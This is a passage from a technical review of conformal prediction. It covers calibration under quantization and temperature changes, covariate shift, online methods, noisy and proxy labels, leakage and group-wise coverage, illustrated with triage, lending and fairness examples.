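They varied two settings that operators often change after calibration, quantization and temperature. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Temperature divides the model's internal scores before the softmax, so a low temperature makes the probabilities more extreme. They tested three levels of precision at four temperatures, for a total of 12 combinations.

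The largest effect was on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, with the models running at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. When Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrated under the same settings, coverage averaged 90.2% against a target of 90%. It averaged 63.9% when they calibrated under the other 11 combinations of settings, and 50.8% under the worst combination for each model.

For example, suppose that at a temperature of 2 a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.33 and a wrong one 0.67, odds of 1 to 2. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the odds to the fourth power, to 1 to 16, and the right answer's probability falls to about 0.06. A threshold that keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.25 would include the right answer at a temperature of 2 but exclude it at 0.5.

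Low temperatures were also the most sensitive in the audit, but Doula and Mühlhäuser found no rule that predicts the damage. On the text classification benchmark DBpedia-14, average coverage under mismatched settings ranged from 80% to 95%, depending on the model.

Operators can fix this kind of shift fairly easily because they control the settings and still have the labelled questions, whereas a hospital with new patients has a harder task. Operators can recalibrate for each combination of settings. If they do not know which combination will be used, they can take the highest of the 12 thresholds, which restored coverage in nearly all cases but made the sets larger.

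### Reweighting old cases

The hospital can reweight its calibration set, using the method from *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), if the mix of readings has changed but patients with the same readings still have the same chance of each urgency level. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to the density ratio, which is how common its readings are among the new patients divided by how common they were in the calibration set.

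In the ambulance example, the ratio is 60/20, or 3, for ambulance patients and 40/80, or 0.5, for walk-ins. The new threshold is roughly the score at which the weighted share of calibration cases reaches 90%. If the ratios are exact, coverage is again at least 90%, but weighting makes the threshold less stable. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 999 weighted patients are equivalent to only about 500 unweighted ones.

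The ratio is easy to get by counting when there are two groups, but with hundreds of inputs it has to be estimated, and the estimate can be badly wrong. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, studied four classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content. Leong estimated the ratios by training a second model to tell old prompts from new ones. For three of the four classifiers, this second model separated them perfectly, which pushed every weight down to the minimum allowed. Because the weights were then all equal, the correction had no effect, and there was no warning that it had failed. Compressing the inputs to 32 numbers raised coverage by 33 points for one classifier and 20.5 for another, but Leong measured this for only one type of shift.

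Perfect separation can also mean that the old data contain nothing comparable to the new cases. If a hospital calibrated only on adults, no weighting of their data will make it represent children.

Another approach does without the ratio. In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), the user fixes the weights in advance, for example by giving recent cases more weight. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes the resulting guarantee as

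$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z,Z^i).$$

$Z$ is the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with case $i$ and the new case swapped. The weights $\tilde w_i$ are scaled so that they and the new case's own share add up to one. When the cases are independent, each distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case $i$ and the new case. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) gives the bound in that form.

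Suppose a lender has 24 monthly batches of cases, all the same size, and its customers change by a distance of 0.01 a month. With equal weights, the average case is 12.5 months old, so coverage could fall by up to 25 points. If the lender halves the weight for every three months of age, the weighted average age is about 4.8 months and coverage could fall by just under 10 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the weights do not weaken the guarantee if the data are in fact exchangeable. But a real lender does not know how fast its customers are changing, so it cannot calculate how far its coverage could fall.

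### Learning from outcomes as they arrive

Online methods adjust the threshold after each case according to whether the set contained the correct answer, so they don't need a description of the shift. In a simple version, the triage hospital raises its threshold by 0.09 after every miss and lowers it by 0.01 after every success. These steps cancel out when exactly one set in ten misses.

The long-run miss rate then stays close to 10% for any sequence of patients. Scores lie between 0 and 1. Once the threshold reaches 1, every set contains every level, so there are no misses and the threshold must come down, and once it drops below 0, every set is empty and it must go up. The threshold therefore never moves more than 1.1 from where it started, so over 1,000 patients the miss rate must be within 1.1 percentage points of 10%. This does not guarantee coverage on a particular day.

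But the hospital has to learn the right level after every prediction. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (August 2026) point out that existing methods typically depend on such feedback, though some can use late or partial feedback. They propose a method for settings where no prediction ever gets feedback. For each case, it either issues a prediction set or gets the label from an expert, never both. It picks the cases for the expert at random, so they are a fair sample of the whole stream, and uses them to work out how each possible threshold would have performed.

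For a stream of $T$ cases the method asks about an expected share of $T^{-1/3}$. If it chooses between $m$ thresholds, expected coverage is at least

$$\beta-\frac{2\sqrt{\ln m}+1}{T^{1/3}},$$

where $\beta$ is a level that the user sets. With six thresholds and a million cases, it asks about 1% of them and can fall at most 3.7 points short of $\beta$. With 8,000 cases it asks about 5%, and the possible shortfall grows to 18 points.

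Skalse and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that sorts prompts into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier's accuracy fell from 79% on plainly worded prompts to 59% on prompts reworded to get past a filter, but coverage stayed above the method's guaranteed minimum on both. At similar coverage, its prediction sets were somewhat larger than those of an online method that saw every label.

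### Betting against exchangeability

The betting tests described earlier are called conformal test martingales. A martingale is a sequence of fair bets, in which the expected stake after the next bet equals the present stake. If the stake $W_t$ starts at 1 and never becomes negative, Ville's inequality says that

$$P\big(W_t \ge c \text{ for some } t\big) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

The limit holds because the bets are fair, so a gambler who stops as soon as the stake reaches $c$ has an average final stake of at most 1 over many attempts. If more than one attempt in $c$ succeeded, those attempts alone would bring the average above 1. Because the limit covers all times at once, a hospital can check its stake after every patient and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays at or below one in $c$.

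In the ambulance example, one p-value in ten is at or below 0.1 while patients are exchangeable. A fair bet could multiply the stake by 2.6 for each such p-value and by about 0.82 for each higher one, since 0.1 × 2.6 + 0.9 × 0.82 is about 1. If coverage has dropped to 74%, 26% of patients have p-values at or below 0.1, and the stake grows by about 11% per patient. It reaches 100 times its starting value after around 45 patients. These multipliers are the best ones for a miss rate of 26%, so a gambler who has to learn the rate will need more patients.

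The inequality holds only if the bets are fair when nothing has changed. Conformal p-values guarantee this because their distribution is known in advance. Leong's betting test instead used an average estimated from 500 earlier scores, so the limit on false alarms did not strictly apply.

Other monitors use only the model's scores, so they do not need outcomes. One of Leong's monitors compared the most recent 100 scores with a reference sample. In 86.8% of trials, it raised an alarm after the shift and none on a matching stream without a shift. The alarm came about 40 cases after the change on average. But Leong created the shifts mostly by switching from harmless to harmful prompts, so the experiment shows only that the monitor detects changes in scores, which can stay the same when accuracy falls. For example, if a new variant of a disease makes the same readings more dangerous, the scores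 do not change and such a monitor raises no alarm.

### Outcomes that nobody records

Suppose a bank grants half of its loan applications, and its prediction sets cover 90% of the customers who got loans. The bank's records of applications, decisions and repayments would be the same whether 15% or 60% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, so any method that works from those records would give the same answer in either case.

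Every method above has this limitation. Weighting can make the files of accepted customers resemble those of rejected applicants, but it assumes that equal files mean equal risk, which is false if the loan officer acted on something outside the file. When someone gets no loan, there is no outcome from which an online method could record a miss or a betting test could compute a p-value. A monitor of scores can't detect the problem either, because the files are the same whether or not the assumption holds.

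Coverage over all applicants could therefore be anywhere from 45%, if the sets would have missed every rejected applicant, to 95%, if they would have missed none. Collecting ten times as many records in the same way would not narrow this range.

To narrow it, the bank needs evidence from elsewhere. *How Costly is Noise?* merged credit records with information on lenders to estimate how often applicants who narrowly missed getting a loan would have defaulted. Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit*, an article on research into home loans, describes how researchers looked at whether rejected applicants had kept up with other debts, such as car loans, because repayment of these debts correlates closely with mortgage default. This works only for people who have other debts, and only if the correlation also holds for rejected applicants.

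The bank could also lend to a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. With a sample of 1,000, it could measure coverage among such applicants to within about three percentage points once the outcomes were known. This is the querying method, except that each label costs whatever the bank loses on the loan. It still would not reach people who never applied, and a hospital could not send urgent patients home at random to find out what happens to them.

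## Recorded labels that differ from what matters

A hospital can see when an outcome is missing from its records, but a wrong entry looks the same as a right one, and calibration uses both in the same way.

If triage staff make the same mistakes with new patients as with calibration patients, coverage of the recorded level stays at 90%, and a check on held-out patients confirms it. But *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) points out that coverage of noisy labels does not extend to the true labels.

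If at most a share $\beta$ of the labels are wrong, the sets miss the true level in at most $\alpha+\beta$ of cases, because a set can miss the true level only if it misses the recorded level or the recorded level is wrong. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 5% wrong labels, true coverage is at least 85% and could be as high as 95%, depending on which labels are wrong. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) uses this argument for AI agents that rely on a learned model of their surroundings.

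### Random mislabelling

Suppose that for a share $e$ of cases, picked at random, a clerk replaces the correct label with one drawn at random from all $k$ classes. In the other cases the recorded label is the true one, so the set contains it at the rate of true coverage. A random label falls into a set of $s$ classes with probability $s/k$. Averaging over all cases gives the formula that Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025) derive in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*:

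$$\text{coverage of recorded labels} = (1-e) \times \text{coverage of true labels} + e \times \frac{\text{mean set size}}{k}.$$

With ten classes, $e = 0.1$, a mean set size of 2.5 and true coverage of 97%, coverage of the recorded labels is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 25%, or about 90%. A developer who calibrates to 90% on these labels gets sets that contain the true answer 97% of the time. The sets are safe but larger than necessary, so a doctor who uses them has to consider more diagnoses.

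The sets grow much faster once $e$ exceeds the permitted error rate. With $e = 0.2$, sets that always contain the true answer get only 80 points of coverage from the unaltered labels. The other ten points have to come from the random labels, which make up 20% of cases, so the sets must contain half of those. That takes half of all the classes on average. Penso and colleagues measured almost exactly this on four collections of photographs, with a 90% target and $e = 0.2$:

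| Dataset | Classes | Mean set size, correct labels | Mean set size, noisy labels | Mean set size, noisy labels with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 6.5 | 50.5 | 9.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 14.9 | 99.7 | 22.6 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 16.6 | 502.6 | 20.9 |

Human labellers can produce the same effect in a milder form. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) used photographs that had each been labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated on one person's labels, which differed from the majority vote for about 5% of the images. With a coverage target of 90%, the prediction sets contained the majority's answer 93% of the time. They conclude that users can safely ignore label noise except in unusual cases. This is true of coverage when the errors are random, but the sets can become large,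 as the table shows.

### Corrections for known noise

A developer who knows $e$ can solve the formula for true coverage:

$$\text{coverage of true labels} = \frac{\text{coverage of recorded labels} - e \times \text{mean set size}/k}{1-e}.$$

The calibration set supplies everything else on the right-hand side for any threshold. The developer tries different thresholds and picks the one at which the estimate reaches 90%. To allow for sampling error, Penso and colleagues add a safety margin of

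$$\frac{1+e}{1-e}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which ensures that true coverage reaches the target with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set. For 999 triage patients, $e = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 5.7 points, so the hospital would aim for an estimate of 95.7%. The margin seems overcautious, since the corrected sets in the experiments had coverage very close to 90% without it.

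Real errors are rarely this uniform. Triage staff probably confuse "immediate" with "urgent" more often than with "routine". A noise matrix describes these patterns by listing the probability of each recorded class for each true class. Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, correct for such errors, and Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, extends the formula above to any invertible noise matrix. Both assume that the error depends only on the true class, so two patients who need immediate care must be equally likely to get the wrong label, even if one has more obvious symptoms. Sesia and colleagues' safety margin also grows with the number of classes. For ImageNet with $e = 0.2$, Penso and colleagues calculate a margin of 47 points, which forces every set to contain all 1,000 classes.

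Someone also has to estimate the noise matrix. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) does this from the noisy data alone. For each class, the method looks for a group of cases in which nearly all have that recorded label, and assumes that these cases truly belong to the class. Suppose it finds 200 patients who look like clear "immediate" cases, and staff recorded 170 of them as immediate, 25 as urgent and 5 as routine. It then estimates that staff record 85% of truly immediate cases as immediate, 12.5% as urgent and 2.5% as routine. De Juan and colleagues prove what they believe is the first bound on the error of such estimates for a finite sample. The bound is useful only if every class has a group of nearly certain cases.

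The estimate also assumes that labeling errors are as common among these clear cases as among the rest of their class. That is doubtful in triage, where staff are more likely to mislabel a patient with vague symptoms than one with an obvious emergency, which would make the estimate too low.

In *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise*, Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer (2025) correct prediction intervals for noise in numerical labels and show how much a wrong assumption about that noise matters. Their model estimated people's ages from chest X-rays. They added bell-shaped noise to the calibration ages, with a standard deviation one fifth that of the ages. Uncorrected intervals contained the true age 96% of the time, against a target of 90%, and were about 60% longer than intervals calibrated on correct ages. When the correction assumed the right amount of noise,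 coverage was 90.6%. When it assumed a quarter too much noise, it narrowed the intervals too far and coverage fell to 88.5%. This shortfall is small, but the noise had exactly the shape that the method assumed.

Related procedures also require knowledge of the noise. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) studies how to select cases whose outcomes probably exceed a cut-off, using a noise matrix that is either known or estimated from 500 separate cases. Online methods adjust the threshold after each reported miss, and *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) shows that their guarantees can fail when those reports are wrong. It also proposes two more robust versions. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a method that removes the coverage error, but only for uniform noise at a known rate.

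### Systematic mislabelling

Random errors in the recorded labels get high scores because no model can predict them, and these high scores make the prediction sets larger. A model can, however, learn errors that follow a pattern. Suppose staff record 20 of every 100 ill patients as healthy, and these 20 have unusual symptoms. A classifier trained on the records learns to associate those symptoms with "healthy". In the extreme case, every prediction set contains only the recorded label. Measured coverage is then 100%, yet 20 of every 100 ill patients get the set {healthy}. An attacker could create the same pattern on purpose.

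Even a comparison with the truth may look reassuring if the disease is rare. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, the sets contain the true state for 980 of the 1,000 (98%).

Calibrating separately for ill patients does not solve the problem, because the hospital can only select those whom staff recorded as ill. If it chooses a threshold that covers 90% of those 80 patients, it covers 72 people. The classifier has learned to call the other 20 healthy, so they have high scores for "ill" and their sets leave it out. Coverage among all 100 ill patients is therefore 72%. Sesia and colleagues prove that the change in a class's coverage is, on average, the share of true members whose scores fall within the threshold minus the same share among recorded members. In this example, the change is 72% minus 90%, a loss of 18 points. The change can also be positive, and usually is when errors are random.

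Einbinder and colleagues saw both effects when they changed 5% of the labels in a simulation with ten classes. Uniform changes raised coverage from 90% to about 94% for a classifier with ideal probabilities. When they exchanged labels between the rarest and the most common classes, coverage fell below 90%. They note that such errors are not uncommon in medicine, because labellers who see few abnormal cases tend to mark them as normal. Their general advice to ignore label noise is therefore too optimistic for a hospital looking for rare diseases.

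A noise matrix would not fix this. Even if it showed that staff record 20% of ill patients as healthy, the correction would treat those patients as a random sample of the ill, when they are the ones the classifier gets wrong. The hospital needs better labels for at least some patients. For example, specialists could re-examine a random sample of 200, and the hospital could calibrate on their conclusions. By the Beta rule, coverage of the specialists' answers would typically be within about two percentage points of the target. The prediction sets might still be large, because the classifier would have learned from the bad records.

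### When experts disagree

Sometimes experts do not agree on which label to record. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) studied photographs of skin conditions that dermatologists had assessed. Confirming a diagnosis can require invasive or expensive tests, so datasets often use the experts' majority vote as the true label.

Suppose six of ten dermatologists say eczema and four say psoriasis. Eczema wins the vote and becomes the recorded label, so the prediction set {eczema} counts as fully correct even though it omits four experts' diagnosis. When Stutz and colleagues calibrated on voted labels with a coverage target of 72%, coverage of the experts' opinions fell short by about ten percentage points on average.

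Their remedy is to draw several labels for each calibration case in proportion to the experts' opinions. In this example, about 60% of the draws would be eczema and 40% psoriasis. The threshold then accounts for the disagreement, and the guarantee covers an opinion drawn from the experts' combined judgement. Stutz and colleagues stress that it does not cover the patient's actual condition, which nobody observed and all ten dermatologists could have misjudged.

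The guarantee also depends on how the developer combines the opinions. In the dermatology data, each expert could give a ranked list. Stutz and colleagues gave a first choice a weight of 1 and a second choice a weight of 1/2, so an expert who ranked eczema above psoriasis contributed two thirds to eczema and one third to psoriasis. Another weighting would give a different target and possibly a different threshold.

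The two studies of human labels seem to disagree because they chose different targets. Einbinder and colleagues treated the majority vote as the truth and one person's dissent as noise, so they found coverage too high, whereas Stutz and colleagues treated dissent as part of the truth and found it too low. The choice hardly matters for photographs of cats and trucks, because people rarely disagree about them. For skin conditions, further opinions may not settle the diagnosis, and a hospital has to decide whether a minority diagnosis should count.

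### Health cost as a measure of health need

A label can be accurate and still be the wrong thing to predict. US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. Future need is hard to measure, but insurers know what each patient costs, so these algorithms commonly predict cost instead. Cost is then a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. The reward score that developers train some AI systems to maximise is also a proxy.

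*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm of this kind. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Because of unequal access to care, less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same level of need, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. This bias cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half. According to the paper, removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. SCAN Health Plan's slides about the study, *dissecting algorithmic bias*, report that the software covered 70 million patients a year and predicted costs accurately.

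The problem is hard to detect because the predictions are accurate. Suppose that two patients are equally ill, but one has poor access to care and will cost $6,000 next year, while the other will cost $10,000. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, it will admit only the second patient when the predictions are perfect. Conformal intervals around both predictions could still contain the actual costs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would also have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable measure. More generally, *Dual-Frontier* states that coverage of a substitute target does not bound the real quantity unless someone proves a link between the two.

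*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) shows that in linear regression, a proxy's error leaves the fitted relationship correct on average if it is uncorrelated with the inputs and with the true outcome. Otherwise, the error systematically distorts predictions. Health cost fails this condition because the gap between cost and need depends on access to care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of risk factors in the same case affects which patients the algorithm identifies. The choice matters because a factor such as a patient's postcode may improve the prediction of cost simply by indicating who has poor access to care.

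The main remedy is to predict something closer to need. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that this can make the algorithm fairer and more accurate. But the new target needs checking too. A count of diagnosed chronic conditions, for example, misses illness in people who never see a doctor. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* therefore includes a check on whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The size of the effect may also differ elsewhere. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues' study covered a single algorithm at one academic medical centre.

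### Cleaning, duplicates and leakage

The choices developers make before calibration, such as deleting suspicious records, can introduce errors. Suppose the triage hospital removes the 50 calibration patients with the highest scores because their labels look wrong. With 949 patients left, the threshold is the 855th smallest score. If the 50 labels were correct, that is also the 855th smallest of the original 999, so coverage for new patients is 85.5%. New patients will still include difficult cases like those the hospital removed.

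More careful cleaning methods use more evidence than a single high score. In *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling*, Liu, Jin and Han (2026) draw many random subsets of the data and train a classifier on each. A wrong label should slightly raise the average error of the subsets that contain it. The method assumes that most labels are correct and that wrongly labelled cases have the same mix of inputs as the others. The second assumption is false if staff mislabel mainly patients with unusual symptoms.

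When a patient's record is duplicated across the training and calibration data, its calibration score is too low because the classifier was trained on that record. Suppose that 200 of the 999 calibration records are copies of training records, all with scores below the threshold. The 900th smallest score is then the 700th smallest among the 799 records that aren't copies, so coverage for new patients is 700/800, or 87.5%. If a fifth of the test records are also copies of training records, measured coverage is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 87.5% = 90%, which matches the target, so the test doesn't reveal the shortfall.

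Duplicates are one form of leakage, in which a model gets information during development that it will not have in use. Leakage can also come from the inputs. If a triage record includes the room where the patient was treated, a classifier can infer the urgency level from the room. The coverage figures for past patients will be correct, but they are little guide to how the classifier will do when a new patient arrives, because that patient has no room yet. To prevent leakage, the hospital can keep all records of one patient in the same part of the data, remove every field that staff fill in later, and compute typical values for missing entries from the training patients alone.

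Even without an outright mistake, reasonable people process data differently. *PCS-UQ* (Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which teams of social scientists, given the same data and question, made choices that led them to opposite conclusions. An ordinary conformal interval starts from one finished dataset, so it does not reflect the uncertainty that comes from such choices.

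### Dataset multiplicity

One way to study such choices is to ask what a model would have predicted if the data had been different. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, use the term "dataset multiplicity" for cases where a dataset has several plausible versions. The developer defines a set of alternative datasets, trains the same algorithm on each, and looks at the range of predictions for one person. The prediction is robust to within $\epsilon$ if no alternative changes it by more than $\epsilon$.

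Their main example is a company that uses current salaries to decide what to pay new employees. A model trained on the recorded salaries predicts $73,000 for one applicant. The company suspects that discrimination has reduced women's pay, so it considers every version of the data in which each woman earns up to $10,000 more than recorded. The predictions for the same applicant then range from $68,000 to $83,000.

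Training a model on every version is impossible, but for linear regression the highest and lowest predictions can be calculated without retraining. The prediction is a weighted sum of the recorded salaries, $\hat y = \sum_i z_i y_i$, and the weights $z_i$ depend only on the inputs. Suppose the data include three women, with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1. The highest prediction comes from raising the first two salaries by $10,000 each, which adds $5,000. The lowest comes from raising only the third, which subtracts $1,000. Meyer and colleagues give an exact solution only for linear models with errors in the labels, and they describe the same calculation as impractical even for decision trees.

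The range is a worst case over the chosen alternatives and has no probability attached, so it does not replace a conformal interval. It also depends on a judgement about what went wrong. If the company decides that men were overpaid, rather than that women were underpaid, it lowers men's salaries in the data and gets a different range. Meyer and colleagues write that any such judgement is normative, and recommend making it with experts in the field and in social science. In their experiments, this judgement affected which people had unreliable predictions.

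### Carrying uncertainty through the whole analysis

PCS-UQ comes from a broader programme that the statistician Bin Yu and colleagues call predictability, computability and stability. The programme asks analysts to check each step of their work against reality, from collecting the data to presenting the results, and to test whether the conclusions survive other reasonable choices. PCS-UQ applies some of this to prediction intervals:

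1. Fit several kinds of model and drop those that predict poorly on held-out data.
2. Draw 1,000 new datasets from the original one, sampling cases with replacement, and retrain the remaining models on each.
3. For each case, take the middle 90% of the predictions from models that did not train on it.
4. Stretch all the intervals by a common factor until they contain 90% of the recorded answers.

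The stretching in step 4 widens uncertain predictions the most. With a factor of 1.5, an interval from 40 to 60 around a median of 50 becomes 35 to 65, while one from 49 to 51 becomes 48.5 to 51.5.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on 17 datasets and reached 90% coverage on all of them. The intervals were 10% to 20% shorter on average than those of two standard conformal methods, and 5% shorter than those of a third that also retrains on resampled data. The tested version has no coverage proof because it uses the same data to choose models and to calibrate, but a modified version with a separate calibration set has one.

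PCS-UQ accounts for the choice of model and for the chance that a different sample would have given a different result. It does not yet account for data-cleaning choices or other human judgements, which Agarwal and colleagues leave to future work. They chose datasets without missing values to avoid the issue. An earlier version, in a textbook by Yu and Rebecca Barter, did include uncertainty from data cleaning.

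A hospital could extend the method by repeating the analysis under each defensible way of cleaning its records, to find predictions that depend on a cleaning choice. But every cleaned version would contain the same labels, so the hospital still couldn't tell from the results that staff under-record the urgency of some patients.

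## Unequal predictions and unequal coverage between groups

Records that understate urgency are particularly harmful when they do so mainly for one group, such as women or older patients, because a model trained on them will systematically underestimate that group's urgency. A model can also harm a group if its prediction sets miss the right answer more often for that group, even if its predictions are not systematically too high or too low. Calibrating separately for each group can correct this unequal coverage, but it does little to correct the underestimates if the bias is in the records.

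### Predictions that are too high or too low for a group

Bellotti and Zhao give Amazon's abandoned recruiting model as an example of the first harm. Prediction sets cannot reveal such a bias if the recorded decisions contain the same bias.

Suppose a company had 100 male and 100 female applicants, all equally qualified, and interviewed 60 of the men and 30 of the women. A model trained on these records reproduces every decision. Each prediction set contains only the recorded decision, so coverage is 100% for both sexes, yet the model recommends women half as often as men. Calibrating separately for women changes nothing, because their coverage is already 100%. Fitting a second model to the first one's errors, as Bellotti and Zhao suggest, doesn't help either, because the first model makes no errors when measured against these records. The company would need some other record, such as how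 well people did in the job.

If the recorded outcomes are accurate, a developer can measure the bias. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Toward None*, trained a neural network on a US survey to predict how much people use medical services. Actual use was at or below the prediction for 51% of non-white people and 45% of white people, so the network tended to overestimate use by non-white people and underestimate use by white people.

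They also describe how to correct prediction intervals for such a bias by calibrating the two ends separately within each group. In the earlier example, women stay in hospital a day longer than predicted on average. Suppose the middle 90% of them stay between two days less and four days more than predicted. The usual method puts both ends of the interval at the same distance from the prediction. Their method would set the ends at two days below and four days above, which moves the midpoint up by a day. The empty row for biased predictions in Bellotti and Zhao's table therefore slightly understates what can be done about them.

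Predictions can differ between groups and still be correct. Romano and colleagues mention Tay-Sachs disease, which is about 100 times more common in infants of Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry than in non-Jewish infants, so a model that predicted equal risk for both groups would be wrong.

### Why definitions of fairness conflict

Bellotti and Zhao name three common definitions of fairness among the many that researchers have proposed. For a tool that flags defendants as likely to reoffend, independence requires it to flag the same share of each group. Separation requires defendants with the same outcome to have the same chance of being flagged, whichever group they belong to. Sufficiency requires flagged defendants to be equally likely to reoffend in every group.

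The table shows an invented example with 100 defendants in each group. The tool satisfies separation because it flags 80% of reoffenders and 20% of the others in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Others flagged | 10 | 16 |
| All flagged | 50 | 32 |
| Share of flagged defendants who reoffend | 80% | 50% |

The tool fails the other two tests because it flags more people in group A, and a flag in group B is much weaker evidence that someone will reoffend. For 80% of the people flagged in group B to be reoffenders, while the tool still flags 16 reoffenders there, it could flag only four of the 80 people who will not reoffend. Separation would then fail, because the tool would wrongly flag 5% of non-reoffenders in group B and 20% in group A. No adjustment satisfies both definitions unless the groups reoffend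 at the same rate or the tool makes no mistakes.

This conflict arises with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher-risk far more often than white defendants, which would violate separation.

More data would make every number in the table more precise, but would not determine which row should be equal across groups. That depends on how much harm a mistake does and who bears it. In parole decisions, Romano and colleagues consider it critical to control how often people who deserve release are denied it, whereas for loans one might argue for equal shares. For Tay-Sachs disease, forcing equal detection rates would conflict with accurate predictions for each group. Romano and colleagues favour separating the estimate of risk from the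 decision about what to do, since a 20% chance of a violent crime does not by itself settle whether to release someone. Bellotti and Zhao leave the choice of fairness definition to the system's stakeholders, within the law.

### Coverage for every kind of case

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) illustrates the second harm with a predictor that has a promised error rate of 5% but errs for 10% of men and no women. Its overall error rate may be 5%, but that is not the rate for either men or women.

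Vovk also measured such a gap in a spam filter. The filter was calibrated on 999 messages and tested on 1,000, and the results were averaged over eight random splits. At a target error rate of 5%, the prediction sets left out the correct label for 3.6% of ordinary emails and 9.1% of spam. Vovk then computed a separate threshold for each label, which brought both rates to about 5.1%. The filter doesn't know in advance whether a new message is spam, so it compares each possible label's score with that label's own threshold.

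Coverage of 90% for every exact description of a patient would be better still, but the earlier argument about copied patients shows that no useful method can guarantee it. Vovk proves that the average set would have to contain at least 90% of all possible answers, or 2.7 of the three triage levels. A procedure that ignores the patient and lists all three levels nine times out of ten meets the same guarantee with the same average set size. Lei and Wasserman (2012) prove the matching result for numerical predictions in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* and suggest guaranteeing coverage for ranges of descriptions instead, such as all patients aged 60 to 70. An exact description may never recur, but many patients fall within a range, so the calibration set can contain many examples of it.

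In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) tried a weaker requirement of 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, however the group is defined. A hospital can meet it by aiming for 99% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fell in one group with a tenth of the patients, that group would still have 90% coverage. But 99% sets are usually much larger than 90% sets, and they prove that essentially no method can meet the requirement with smaller sets.

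The problem is that the guarantee must hold "however anyone defines the group". If no two patients have exactly the same description, a list of descriptions can pick out any set of patients, including those whose answers the method misses. Suppose it misses 2% of patients. Those patients and another 8% of the population form a group that makes up a tenth of the population and has a miss rate of 20%. Nobody could write that list in advance, but the guarantee has to hold for every population. The proof therefore applies it to a long, finite list of patients in which each description has one fixed answer.

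A useful guarantee is possible again if the groups come from a limited collection, such as age bands or sets of patients similar to a given one. If a patient belongs to several groups, Barber and colleagues use the largest threshold among them. A richer collection requires more calibration cases.

### Calibrating each group separately

Mondrian conformal prediction uses the simplest such collection, a fixed division into groups that do not overlap. It splits the calibration set by group and computes a threshold for each. In the earlier ambulance example, one shared threshold covered 98% of walk-in patients and 58% of ambulance patients. With 799 walk-ins and 200 ambulance patients in the calibration set, the Mondrian thresholds are the 720th smallest walk-in score and the 181st smallest ambulance score. Both groups then get at least 90% coverage on average over calibration sets. Overall coverage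 also stays at or above 90% if the mix of groups changes, for example if ambulance patients become 60% of arrivals, as long as the distribution of patients within each group stays the same.

The first drawback of calibrating by group is that someone has to name the groups in advance. Calibrating by sex guarantees 90% coverage for women as a whole, but coverage could still be 100% for younger women and 80% for older women. According to *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, the guarantee does not extend to groups outside the chosen division. The hospital also has to know each patient's group, and the law sometimes forbids decision makers from using it. Romano and colleagues reply that ignoring the group can itself be unfair. Women usually pose a lower risk of later violence than men with similar criminal records, so a gender-neutral score can exaggerate their risk. Some US jurisdictions,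 such as Wisconsin, therefore use gender-specific tools.

Finer divisions also leave less data for each group. Two sexes, five age bands and six ethnic groups make 60 combinations, with an average of about 17 of the 999 calibration patients in each. With 17 scores, the threshold is the largest one, so a single unusual patient determines the size of every set in that group. Vovk advises against letting a typical category fall below about 100 cases, which here would require about 6,000 calibration patients. Even 6,000 is too few if some combinations are rare, as they are when a group is under-represented in the data.

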